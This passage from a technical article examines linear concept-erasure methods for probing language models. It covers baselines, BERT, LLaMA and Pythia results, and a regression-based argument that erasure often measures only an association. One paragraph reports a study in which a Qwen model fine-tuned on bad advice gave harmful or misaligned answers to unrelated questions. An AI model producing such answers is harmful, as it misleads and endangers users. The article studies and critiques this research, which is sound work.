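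A coding mistake can make step 4 fail. Jiang points out that for models built like Pythia, a family of open language models, standard software returns the last "hidden state" after a final normalization, whereas an edit to the last layer changes the vector before that normalization. If researchers fit the eraser on one vector and apply it to the other, they won't get an error message, but they may not have erased the concept.

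For the shift in step 5, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives word w the probability p(w), and the model with edited vectors gives it q(w), the divergence is

Σ p(w) log( p(w) / q(w) )

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it can detect changes that accuracy misses. In the ten-word example, LEACE leaves accuracy at 100%, but the average divergence is 0.09.

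### What each comparison can rule out

The random-direction comparison tests whether erasing that many directions would hurt the model whatever they contained. If erasing random directions does as much damage as erasing the concept's directions, the drop is no evidence that the model uses the concept. If it does less, the concept's directions mattered more to the model than random ones, but that may be because of other information they carry, such as features correlated with the concept.

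The damage this comparison does to the model depends on how many directions are deleted. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that a random direction in a space of d dimensions has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction. Deleting k random directions therefore removes, on average, a share k/d of any direction the readout uses. In BERT's 768-dimensional space, deleting 12 directions removes under 2% and barely affects the model, while deleting 738 removes 96% and almost disables it.

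For the restored-label comparison, Elazar and colleagues attached 32 numbers to each edited vector, using a separate learned set for each label value, and retrained the final step. If performance doesn't recover, the erasure probably removed something that the label can't replace. If it recovers, the label and the rest of the edited vector are together enough for the task.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. Retraining can repair damage without the label, as it did in the ten-word example. The label can also give the model information it never had. When BERT has to guess a hidden word, telling it that the word is a determiner rules out most of the vocabulary. In that version of the test, BERT got 56.98% of words right before the erasure, and 66.49% after Elazar and colleagues had erased coarse part of speech and then restored it. Accuracy ended up higher than it was before the erasure,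 so the gain was more than a recovery.

A better design retrains the readout in four conditions, on the original vectors and on the edited ones, each with and without the label, instead of using the original accuracy as the target. If the edited vectors do as well as the originals when both have the label, the erasure removed nothing the task needs that the label can't supply. If the edited vectors do nearly as well without the label as with it, retraining alone explains the recovery. For visible words, Elazar and colleagues ran one of the extra conditions, adding labels and retraining with nothing erased. Accuracy was 3 to 4 points above the original 94%, so a full recovery would be about 97 or 98%.

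### The 2020 results on BERT

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six properties from BERT's last layer. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly when they were visible in the input. A dependency label is a word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, to another word.

| Property | Directions deleted | Original | Random directions | Concept erased | Label restored |
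|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest case. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. The KL divergence was 3.21 for part of speech and 0.36 for random directions. Restoring the label brought accuracy to about the same level as providing labels and retraining without erasure.

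The dependency result is much weaker. Erasing dependency labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 points, but erasing random directions lowered it by 82, or 94% as much. INLP ran for 18 rounds and deleted 41 directions in each, one per label. This removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions and left almost nothing for the final step to use. Restoring the label brought accuracy back to only 74%, and Elazar and colleagues accept that the erasure must have removed unrelated features too. They still list dependency labels among the properties that matter for word prediction, but these results give that claim little support.

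Removing phrase boundaries changed almost nothing, although probes had found them with 83 to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT's final step doesn't use them and that earlier layers may. (What an unchanged output can establish is a harder question, which needs its own treatment.)

Elazar and colleagues also looked at which words BERT got wrong. With the target word hidden, erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17%, while erasing random directions left it at 84%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the examples they inspected, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or a verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after it.

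This pattern is better evidence than the overall drop, because there is no obvious reason why general damage would turn function words into nouns and verbs. But erasing any feature that separates function words from other words, such as word frequency, could produce the same errors.

### A replication with three erasers

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the test for the first three properties and compared INLP with mean projection and LEACE. Each cell gives accuracy after erasing the concept, then accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions. The original accuracy was again 94.12%.

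| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.74 / 4.67 | 79.49 / 93.98 | 86.82 / 93.71 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 / 4.86 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 70.96 / 94.01 |
| Coarse part of speech | 72.95 / 90.21 | 86.87 / 94.05 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the test gave no evidence that BERT used those two. With the other two methods, targeted deletion did more damage every time, which is the result needed to infer that BERT uses a property. These results come from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say repeat runs were similar.

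The reversal under INLP is partly due to how the deleted directions were counted. The 779 directions that INLP deleted for dependency labels overlapped, so deleting them reduced the rank of the test vectors (the number of independent dimensions they span) by only 629, from 739 to 110. Random directions hardly ever overlap completely, so deleting 779 of them removes the entire vector. BERT then gives the same prediction for every word, and 4.67% is presumably how often that prediction is right. For fine part of speech, deleting 765 random directions left three dimensions, while INLP left about 122. A fair comparison would match the reduction in rank instead of the number of directions deleted.

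The 2020 test with hidden words had the same problem. INLP used 820 nominal directions for dependency labels, and BERT scored 4.67% after either targeted or random deletion, so the comparison could not distinguish their effects.

The effects also shrank a lot, which is more striking than the change of order. BERT lost 87 points when dependency labels were erased in 2020, but only 7 when they were erased with LEACE. For coarse part of speech, the loss fell from 32 points to 4. New probes did about as badly after LEACE as after INLP, so most of the original loss seems to have come from deleting information other than the concept. The two gentler methods also give different losses for dependency labels, 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. The size of the drop therefore makes little sense as a measure of the concept's importance unless the report names the eraser.

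Restoring the labels brought accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, and to between 87% and 97% after INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues took this to confirm that the missing labels had caused the drop. However, they had to change the readout to make room for the labels, and before retraining, the changed readout got at most 6% of the words right. Most of the rise to 97% therefore came from repairing the readout, and we can't tell how much the labels contributed without a comparison readout retrained on the edited vectors alone.

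### Erasing at one layer and at every layer

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues reran the BERT test in 2023 with 18 part-of-speech tags, editing one layer at a time and letting the later layers run. LEACE changed accuracy only mildly until layer 8, before the peak at layer 11 mentioned earlier. The early effects may be small because later layers recover the concept. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy.

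Scrubbing prevents this by erasing the concept at every layer. Belrose and colleagues applied it to Meta's LLaMA and to Pythia, and measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower scores are better. A model that scores 0.62 could in principle compress 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, to 620 bits. They also ran SAL, an earlier linear eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations among the numbers in the vector. The last column shows the score of a predictor that ignores context and gives each token a fixed probability based on how common it is.

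| Model | Original | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

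Scrubbing made the models much worse, which Belrose and colleagues call strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. But three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context. Missing information cannot explain that, because a model with no information about the preceding text could still score 2.66 by predicting common tokens at their usual rates. Pythia 12B scored 3.20, so at least 0.54 of its 2.58-bit increase must have another cause, most likely that the frozen layers don't work properly on vectors unlike the ones they normally receive. The true share could be much larger, because a model without part-of-speech information should still be able to use other aspects of the context.

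SAL and LEACE both remove all linear information about the part-of-speech tags, yet SAL did two and a half times as much damage on LLaMA 7B. That difference can't be due to part of speech. Belrose and colleagues conclude that they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used only SAL. The estimate from LEACE could also be too high.

Erasing random directions had almost no effect, as expected when so few are removed. For LLaMA 7B, it was fewer than 20 of 4,096, or less than half a percent of the space. The largest random effect was in Pythia 160M, whose vectors have the fewest dimensions.

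### Why random directions are a weak comparison

Representations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others. A random direction in a d-dimensional space mixes all of them, so on average it carries 1/d of the total variance. Directions that encode a concept usually carry much more. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, measured both in five models, using a direction that predicts how distressed or composed a sentence sounds. The learned direction carried between 1.6% and 4.8% of the variance, while random directions averaged between 0.05% and 0.26%. Deleting the learned direction therefore changes the representations far more, and we'd expect it to do more harm even if the model did not use the concept.

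The gap between the effects of deleting a concept's direction and deleting a random one grows with the number of dimensions. *Geometric Evolution Maps* reports that deleting a concept's direction reduced the separation between classes 2,552 times as much as deleting a random one, the median over 472 pairs of a concept and a model. The paper acknowledges that its random baseline reflects the number of dimensions and not the concept. A large ratio is therefore almost guaranteed in a model with many dimensions.

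Such comparisons are still common. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a Qwen model on bad advice, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. Deleting a small set of "persona" directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. But the model's vectors have 5,120 dimensions, so deleting a few random directions removed very little. The targeted deletion also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on, so it affected much more than the answers to unrelated questions.

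A weak comparison can also mislead in the other direction, by making it look as if a model does not use something it must be using. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In their data the two sentences differ by a single noun phrase, and the answer depends on how the two phrases are related (for example, whether the second is more general than the first) and on whether the context preserves or reverses the inference. For example, "I own a poodle" implies "I own a dog", but negation reverses the inference, so "I don't own a dog" implies "I don't own a poodle".

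They erased each feature with INLP from the vector that goes into the model's final classifier. One model, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on such inferences, had an accuracy of 79.79%. This table shows what happened to it:

| Erased | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | +0.06 |
| Type of context | −0.09 |
| Both features together | +0.32 |
| The correct answer itself | −1.57 |

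Removing a few random directions had no effect either. By the usual rule, the model used neither feature, nor even the information that separates one answer from another. That can't be true of a model that answers nearly 80% of the questions correctly. Only one of the five models tested lost much accuracy, 16.5 points, when the correct answer was erased.

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too little, because the labels have only a few values and the vectors may store the same information many times. They also describe the final classifier as linear. If it was, it was itself a linear probe, and it still predicted the answer 78% of the time. In that case the erasure had failed, even though newly trained probes had dropped to 41%. But RoBERTa's standard classifier has a nonlinear layer, which may have used information that linear probes miss.

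They got more sensible results by reversing the edit and keeping only the directions that the probes had found, which they call mnestic probing. Accuracy then rose steeply for the answer label and for the two features combined. For the type of context alone, it rose little faster than when they added random directions. A single random draw is not enough for this comparison, because as few as three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full vector and sometimes did far worse.

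### Stronger comparisons

**Shuffled labels.** The researcher shuffles the concept labels among the examples and erases the shuffled concept with the same method. With mean projection, the deleted direction is then the difference between the averages of two random groups of examples. This direction tends to lie where the representation varies most, so deleting it is a larger edit than deleting a random direction. In one of Zhao's models, deleting the real direction lowered a new probe's R² from 0.79 to 0.50, while deleting one learned from shuffled labels left it at 0.79. Zhao's shuffled-label directions came from a regression instead of class averages, and they still carried much less variance than the real one, so shuffling doesn't fully match the size of the real edit.

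How the labels are shuffled also matters. Elazar and colleagues tried a version in which every occurrence of a word gets the same random tag. Erasing these tags hurt BERT's performance more than erasing random directions did, but less than erasing the real property. They distrust this comparison because it removes information about which word is which, which BERT needs for its task of predicting words. Shuffling the labels separately for each occurrence avoids this problem.

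One comparison is to erase **another concept that is equally easy to decode**. It should have the same number of values, a similar probe accuracy and no obvious role in the task. If erasing it does as much harm, the drop for the concept of interest isn't specific to that concept. In the BERT experiment, phrase boundaries are close to such a control. They were easy to decode, and erasing them did no harm, so deleting decodable information doesn't always damage BERT. The match is imperfect because INLP deleted only 22 to 36 directions for phrase boundaries, compared with 264 for coarse part of speech.

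**Directions matched on variance.** Jiang drew random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's. Deleting them reduced accuracy by at most 0.004 in relative terms across 32 combinations of model, task and layer. Jiang also found that the probe direction carried no more variance than a random one in a version of Mamba (a different kind of language model) trained to track whether a count is odd or even. Deleting the probe direction from that model reduced its accuracy by just 0.02%, but erasing the whole subspace removed almost all of its accuracy.

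Another way to match the direction is to draw two random vectors with the same covariance as real representations and use their difference. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that moving a representation along such directions changed GPT-2's predictions more than moving it equally far in purely random directions. This explained much of an earlier puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of a few learned directions. Their small errors had seemed to disrupt the model far more than random changes of the same size, but they did not look unusual when compared with changes along the covariance-matched directions.

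The strictest option is to compare the real edit with a random one that disrupts the model equally. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), a study of adding directions instead of deleting them, uses random edits that disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as its own edits do. It reports an average effect on the intended behavior of 0.124 for its own edits and close to zero for the random ones. For erasure, the equivalent would be to enlarge the random edit until it disrupts the model as much as the real one on text where the concept shouldn't matter, and then compare their effects on text where it should.

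Researchers should repeat either comparison with many draws and report the spread. Twenty draws, the number in that steering study, are enough to see whether an effect stands out but too few to estimate a small p-value. It also helps to plot the damage against the number of deleted directions. In Jiang's small networks, deleting random directions started to hurt performance on the bracket task after about 32 of 128, so a drop measured at 20 directions isn't comparable to one at 60.

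## What the measured change is in regression terms

The random-direction comparison can show that erasing a concept does more harm than deleting arbitrary directions, but not what the size of that harm measures. If the readout is linear and stays frozen, oracle erasure changes the output by exactly what a regression of the output on the concept label predicts. We can run that regression on the unedited model, so in this case we learn nothing new from the erasure about what the model uses.

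The argument combines a theorem from econometrics with one from the work on erasure. We assume that H and S have mean 0, like Z, to keep the formulas short. As before, σ is the list of covariances between Z and each coordinate of H.

### The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Economists often want the slope for one variable with another held fixed. The obvious way is to put both variables into one regression. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which takes its name from papers published in 1933 and 1963, says that a two-step procedure always gives the same slope:

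1. Regress the variable of interest on the control and keep the residuals.
2. Regress the outcome on those residuals.

The proof is short. Suppose the regression with both variables is S = aZ + bC + e, where the error e is uncorrelated with Z and C. Split C into the part that Z predicts and a residual, C = dZ + C̃. Substituting this gives

S = (a + bd)Z + bC̃ + e

Since C̃ is uncorrelated with both Z and e, a regression of S on C̃ alone has slope b.

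In the ten-word example, S = 2C. The residuals of the ending number have a covariance of 1.28 with S and a variance of 0.64, so the slope is 1.28/0.64 = 2, which is the weight the model puts on the ending.

To get the slope for part of speech, we instead subtract from Z what the ending predicts. The residuals are 0.4 for the four typical nouns, 1.6 for "dog", −1.6 for "mention" and −0.4 for the other verbs. Their covariance with S is zero, so the slope is 0, which is also correct. The procedure gives the slope of whichever variable we turned into residuals. Erasing part of speech turns the other numbers in H into residuals, so if the theorem applies at all after an erasure, it applies to those other numbers.

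Ding notes that also replacing the outcome with its residuals doesn't change the slope, but it does change the remaining errors. If we regress the original scores on the residual endings, the average squared error is 1.44, the same error that remained earlier after we retrained the readout. If we first subtract from S what part of speech predicts, the error is zero. Ding also warns that the theorem is pure algebra, and that only an experiment can hold something constant in the world.

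### Oracle erasure with a frozen readout

EleutherAI proved that oracle erasure is step 1 of this procedure. The erased vector

H′ = H − σZ

is the residual from regressing H on Z. The regression runs in the opposite direction from a probe, since it predicts the vector from the label. The proof takes the coordinates one at a time. Among all variables uncorrelated with Z, the regression residual is the closest to the original coordinate, so doing this for every coordinate gives the smallest possible edit to the whole vector, however we weight the coordinates against each other.

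Now pass the erased vector through a frozen linear readout S = w·H:

S′ = w·(H − σZ) = S − (w·σ)Z

The number w·σ is the covariance between S and Z. Because Z has variance 1, w·σ is also the slope from regressing S on Z alone. The change in the output, (w·σ)Z, is therefore the fitted value of that regression. Its mean square is (w·σ)², and dividing this by the variance of S gives the regression's R², the squared correlation between the output and the concept.

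In the theorem's terms, the frozen test replaces the outcome with its residuals, which the theorem does not require, and does not estimate a slope.

The same holds for concepts with many values. With 12 part-of-speech tags, the fitted value for a word is the average score of all words with its tag. Oracle erasure subtracts from every noun's score the average noun score minus the overall average, and does the same for every other tag. With a linear readout, a researcher can calculate these changes without erasing anything, by running the model normally and comparing each tag's average score with the overall average.

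An association like this can't separate a model that reads the concept from one that doesn't. Add a third number U to the vector, with variance 1 and no correlation with Z or C, and compare two models:

- Model 1 computes S = 2C and ignores the stored part of speech.
- Model 2 computes S = 1.2Z + 1.6U and ignores the ending.

Both outputs have variance 4 and a slope of 1.2 on Z. Oracle erasure changes each word's score by the same amount, 1.2Z, in both models.

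The result also depends on the dataset, even when the model's weights stay the same. If part of speech and ending were uncorrelated in the test words, erasure would not change Model 1's output. If their correlation were 0.9, erasure would change 81% of the output's variance.

### LEACE with a frozen readout

LEACE doesn't have the true label, so it works from ẑ, the label that a linear regression predicts from h. The formula given earlier was r(h) = h − σẑ/R², where R² is the share of the label's variance that H predicts. This is a regression residual too, from regressing H on ẑ. The slope in that regression is a covariance divided by a variance:

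- The covariance between H and ẑ is σ, because the prediction error Z − ẑ is uncorrelated with H.
- The variance of ẑ is R², because Z has variance 1.

The slope is therefore σ/R², and the residual is the LEACE formula. So LEACE changes the output of a frozen linear readout by (w·σ)ẑ/R². The mean square of this change is (w·σ)²/R², which is the oracle result divided by R².

In the ten-word example H predicts Z perfectly, so the two erasers agree. When H predicts Z badly, LEACE has the larger effect. Suppose the model stored part of speech as Z plus unrelated noise of variance 1. The readout still ignores the stored label and computes 2C, but R² falls from 1 to 0.61, and the share of output variance that LEACE changes rises from 36% to 59%. Because the noise makes the stored label less accurate, the probe gives more weight to the ending, and LEACE then deletes more of the ending.

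This complicates any study that uses LEACE to compare two concepts or two layers. A concept can look more important because the model stores it less clearly. With a linear readout, multiplying the LEACE result by R² recovers the oracle result, so researchers should report the probe's R² alongside the change in behavior.

### Retraining the readout

Retraining the readout is step 2 of the theorem. Regressing S on the erased vector H′ gives coefficients on H that control for Z, and these do differ between the two models above. The retrained readout has weights of 2 on the ending and 0 on U for Model 1, and 0 and 1.6 for Model 2. The stored part-of-speech number has no coefficient because it is zero for every word after erasure. In Model 1 the ending therefore accounts for the whole slope of 1.2 on part of speech, so that slope is omitted variable bias.

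Researchers usually retrain the readout on the task's correct answers rather than on the model's original scores. The calculation then no longer uses the original weights w, so the result doesn't describe the model's own readout. The frozen test measures how much of this model's output varies with the concept, while the refitted test measures how well a new readout could do the task without a linear signal of the concept. A model could therefore fail one test and pass the other, with both results correct.

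*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) applies the theorem by name in a refitted test of networks trained on molecules. The test subtracts the part of each network's representation that the molecule's composition predicts, then fits a new linear model to predict an electronic property, the gap between two energy levels, from what remains. When the property is also replaced by its residuals, what remains of the best network's representation explains 83% of the variation that composition leaves unexplained, and what remains of the worst network's explains 17%. The figures are much lower when the property is left as it was, because the total then includes variation due to composition, but the ranking of the networks hardly changes. These results are good evidence about what the representations contain beyond composition, but not about what the networks' own output layers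 use, because the test never runs those layers.

The choice of eraser also matters when the readout is frozen, but not when it is retrained. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a readout retrained on either makes the same predictions. The theorem requires a readout that depends on the vector only through a weighted sum, a loss with a single best solution, and no regularization (a penalty on large weights). For a two-class concept, LEACE, SAL and mean projection all delete only σ, so the theorem applies to them. They produce different edited vectors, but an invertible linear map converts one set into another, and a retrained readout can adjust its weights to compensate, which a frozen one can't do.

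Holstege and colleagues also introduce an eraser called SPLICE. It deletes σ like the others, but it moves the vectors in a way that keeps their covariance with a task label exactly the same. The table includes results for SPLICE and the other erasers on the ten words, with the ending as SPLICE's task label. The readout is retrained to reproduce the original scores with the least squared error.

| Eraser | "decision", frozen readout | Output variance changed, frozen readout | "decision", retrained readout |
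|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle erasure | 0.8 | 36% | 0.8 |
| LEACE | 0.8 | 36% | 0.8 |
| Mean projection | 0.59 | 40% | 0.8 |
| SPLICE | 1.25 | 56% | 0.8 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 100% | 0 |

LEACE, mean projection and SPLICE each leave only a multiple of C − 0.6Z for each word. They scale it differently, and because the readout is frozen, the score changes with the scale. SPLICE changes the output most of the three because it scales up what remains to preserve the covariance with the task. INLP deletes a second direction, so retraining cannot restore its scores.

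The differences are large in real models too. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts about a profession, such as one beginning "the plumber wanted that", and measured the log-odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. Each profession has a stereotype score (high for "plumber", low for "nurse") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). They erased the stereotype score from the last layer, kept the readout frozen, and regressed the log-odds on both scores. The table shows how many times larger the odds of "he" become when the factual score rises by one.

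| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

For the stereotype score, the same figure fell from between 3.59 and 3.98 to between 0.79 and 0.88 with all three erasers. (A value of 1 would mean no relation.) The erasers therefore gave similar figures for the concept they erased, but their highest and lowest figures for factual gender differ by a factor of about four to seven, depending on the model. With SAL and LEACE, the factual figure fell, and a researcher could easily mistake this for an effect of removing stereotypes. With SPLICE, it rose well above its original value in two of the three models, so the edit strengthened a feature it was meant only to preserve.

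Retraining with regularization makes the choice of eraser matter again, because the penalty depends on how large the weights have to be. When Holstege and colleagues retrained classifiers this way on biographies and on toxic comments, SPLICE did better than LEACE and SAL, and its advantage grew as the erased concept became more correlated with the task. They have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

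### The unused concept passes both standard comparisons

We can now run the full test on a model that we know ignores the concept. We combine Z and C with 766 other numbers to make a vector as long as BERT's. Each added number has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with everything else. The readout is still S = 2C, so it gives zero weight to Z and to the added numbers.

Erasing part of speech, with the true label or with LEACE, changes 36% of the output variance. Deleting a random direction changes 1/768 (0.13%) of it on average, so the concept's effect is 276 times as large. Comparing against more random directions would not help, because only about one in twenty would change more than 0.5% of the variance.

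For the restored-label comparison, we attach Z to the erased vector and retrain. The ending number is now C − 0.6Z, and

2(C − 0.6Z) + 1.2Z = 2C

so the new readout reproduces every original score exactly. The four-condition version of the comparison gives the same verdict. With the label, the erased vectors do as well as the originals. Without it, the retrained readout is left with the average squared error of 1.44, so retraining alone doesn't explain the recovery.

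The model ignores part of speech, yet by the usual rules this is a clear positive result. Erasing the concept's direction does far more damage than erasing a random one, and giving the label back repairs all of it. The repair is complete because the erasure removed exactly the part of the ending that part of speech predicts, so the label is a perfect substitute for it.

This would happen with any linear readout. Rearranging the formula for oracle erasure gives

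S = w·H′ + (w·σ)Z

so if we keep the old weights and give the label a weight of w·σ, every original score comes back, whatever the model reads. After oracle erasure, the restored-label comparison can't fail for a linear readout.

LEACE can fail this test for a reason unrelated to whether the model uses the concept. It removes (w·σ)ẑ/R² from the output, and the true label best predicts that quantity as (w·σ)Z. The removed quantity has a mean square of (w·σ)²/R² and the prediction has a mean square of (w·σ)², so the label restores a share R² of what LEACE removed. With the noisy stored label, that share is 61%. In a linear model, the degree of recovery therefore measures how well H predicts the concept, because the readout's weights cancel out.

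Elazar and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that performance may recover even when the erasure has removed unrelated properties, because the model can use the label to make up for the damage. They still treat full recovery as evidence that the property is enough to account for the drop. The label does account for the whole drop in the running example, but it doesn't follow that the model was using the property.

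### Where the algebra stops

All of this assumes that the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in H. The assumption holds exactly in one common setup, where H is a language model's final vector, after any normalization, and the output is the difference between two words' log-probabilities. Most language models end by computing a weighted sum of the final vector for each word in the vocabulary, then turning these sums into probabilities. A word's log-probability is its own sum minus a term that is the same for every word. That term cancels in the difference between two log-probabilities, so the difference is linear in the final vector. The "he" and "she" experiment uses a score of this kind. When someone applies oracle erasure to the final vector in this setup, the size of the change in the score is exactly the R².

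Accuracy, log loss and KL divergence are not linear in the vector, so they can reveal more than R². But they are still functions of the erased scores, and for a linear readout those scores contain only what is left after subtracting an association.

If the edit comes at an earlier layer, the output is some nonlinear function f of H. For a small edit, calculus gives

f(H) − f(H − σZ) ≈ (g·σ)Z

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each number in H. The gradient takes the place of the weights w, but it usually differs from one input to the next. The link to R² needs it to be roughly constant over all the inputs and along the whole path of each edit. Two small changes to the readout of the ten-word model show how badly the link can break.

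Suppose the readout uses only the sign of the ending number, so that S is 2 for a positive number and −2 for a negative one. The original scores are the same as before, and their R² on part of speech is still 36%. After oracle erasure or LEACE, every ending number keeps its sign, so no score changes, even though the regression predicts an effect.

Now suppose the readout multiplies the two stored numbers, S = ZC, so the score's sign shows whether a word's part of speech matches its ending. The score is 1 for eight words and −1 for "dog" and "mention". Nouns and verbs both average 0.6, so the regression of S on part of speech has an R² of zero. But erasure sets the stored part of speech to zero, which makes every score 0. In this model, erasure reveals that the score depends on the stored part of speech, while the regression does not.

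So in a nonlinear network, erasure can provide information that an association can't, but some of that information may be about how the network handles vectors it never received in training. Every number in the original vectors for the ten words is 1 or −1. After LEACE, the first number is 0 for every word and the second is as large as 1.6. A linear readout applies the same rule to these values as to any others, but training never tested what a nonlinear readout does with them.

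Ding's example shows why the original data may be a poor guide. If y is x² plus noise and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight line is flat. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best slope is 1, and between −1 and 0 it is −1. The slope changes only because the data lie on a different part of the same curve. Similarly, an edit can move vectors to a region where the slopes are ones that no regression on the original vectors would have found.

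Making the edit small helps only up to a point. *LEACE* (Belrose et al.) describes its measure of edit size as a local quadratic approximation to other measures of how far the edited vectors have moved. A local approximation holds for small changes, and removing a concept that accounts for much of a representation's variance is not a small change. An edit at one layer also changes the vectors at later layers, so the effect of even a small edit can grow before it reaches the output.

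A researcher can check how far the linear account applies by comparing its predictions with the measured changes. For oracle erasure, the predicted change for each example is the average score of its class minus the overall average, which can be computed before any editing. If the measured changes match the predictions, the experiment has found an association between the output and the concept, and the report should describe it as one. If they don't match, the difference comes from nonlinearity. The model may combine the concept with something else, as in S = ZC, or the edited vectors may be unlike anything the later layers were trained on. The same check works for LEACE if the regression uses ẑ in place of the label.

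## Ruling out features that go with the concept

Erasing part of speech changed the scores of the ten-word model even though its readout uses only the ending. Omitted variable bias is the part of an estimated effect that belongs to a correlated variable left out of the analysis, and a short formula gives its size. Suppose S = aZ + bC + e, where e is uncorrelated with Z and C, and let d be the slope of C on Z. Then a regression of S on Z alone gives

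measured slope = a + b × d

The model's reliance on the concept is a, the slope on the concept with the other feature held fixed. In the ten-word model, a is 0, b is 2 and d is 0.6, so the whole measured slope of 1.2 is bias. Each omitted feature adds its own b × d, and many weak features can add up to a large effect.

The bias can also hide reliance on the concept. A readout that computes S = 3Z − 5C gives the concept a large weight, but its measured slope is 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0, so oracle erasure would leave its scores unchanged.

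Erasure can even create a dependence on the concept. After oracle erasure, the frozen readout computes 2C − 1.2Z. "Decision" and "mention" have the same ending and both scored 2 before erasure, but they now score 0.8 and 3.2 because the model's output depends on part of speech, which it previously ignored.

The bias disappears if b or d is zero. The model's weights fix b, but d depends on the examples, which a researcher can choose.

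### Classifiers that never used the concept

Kumar and colleagues studied this problem in classifiers they had trained not to use a concept. They attribute the problem partly to the probe. We'd expect a probe for part of speech to use a word's ending whenever that improves its guesses, but they prove that it may do so even when the concept's own features already allow perfect accuracy.

The proof is about max-margin probes, which separate two classes with the widest possible gap to the nearest examples. Support vector machines work this way, and logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on separable classes. A small change to the ten-word example shows the effect. The stored label number becomes 2 for "dog" and −2 for "mention" but stays 1 or −1 for the other words. A probe that uses only the label number classifies every word correctly, with a gap of 1. The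 words nearest its boundary are the eight typical ones, whose endings agree with their part of speech. Tilting the probe towards the ending therefore moves all eight further from the boundary. It also brings "dog" and "mention" closer, but they start at a distance of 2. The probe with the widest gap, 1.34, weights the label number twice as heavily as the ending.

Accuracy is 100% both before and after the tilt, so the tilt only widens the gap. This doesn't happen with the original ten words, because "dog" and "mention" are as close to the boundary as the other words. The lemma requires the correlated feature to agree with the label only for the examples nearest the boundary, and a small group of examples can satisfy this.

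INLP then deletes the tilted direction. In the modified example the score of "decision" falls from 2 to 0.8 and the score of "mention" rises from 2 to 3.2. The theorem on INLP describes this kind of damage in general:

- If the probe gives weight to both kinds of feature, the first deletion mixes them, and later deletions can't undo the mixing. A classifier that ignored the concept may now depend on it.
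- If the probe gives weight only to the correlated features, the first deletion damages those and leaves the concept untouched.
- Every further deletion shortens the vectors, unless the new probe's direction lies in the span of the earlier ones. After enough rounds nothing is left.

These results assume two-valued labels, a fixed representation and separate coordinates for the concept and the task. Real networks may not satisfy these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained each classifier only on examples with the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help. They then froze the classifier and applied 20 rounds of INLP, using data in which the concept and the correct answer agreed in 50% (no correlation) to 99% of examples.

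| Data | Task | Erased concept | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | Chance at every level of agreement |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Chance, except at 50% agreement |
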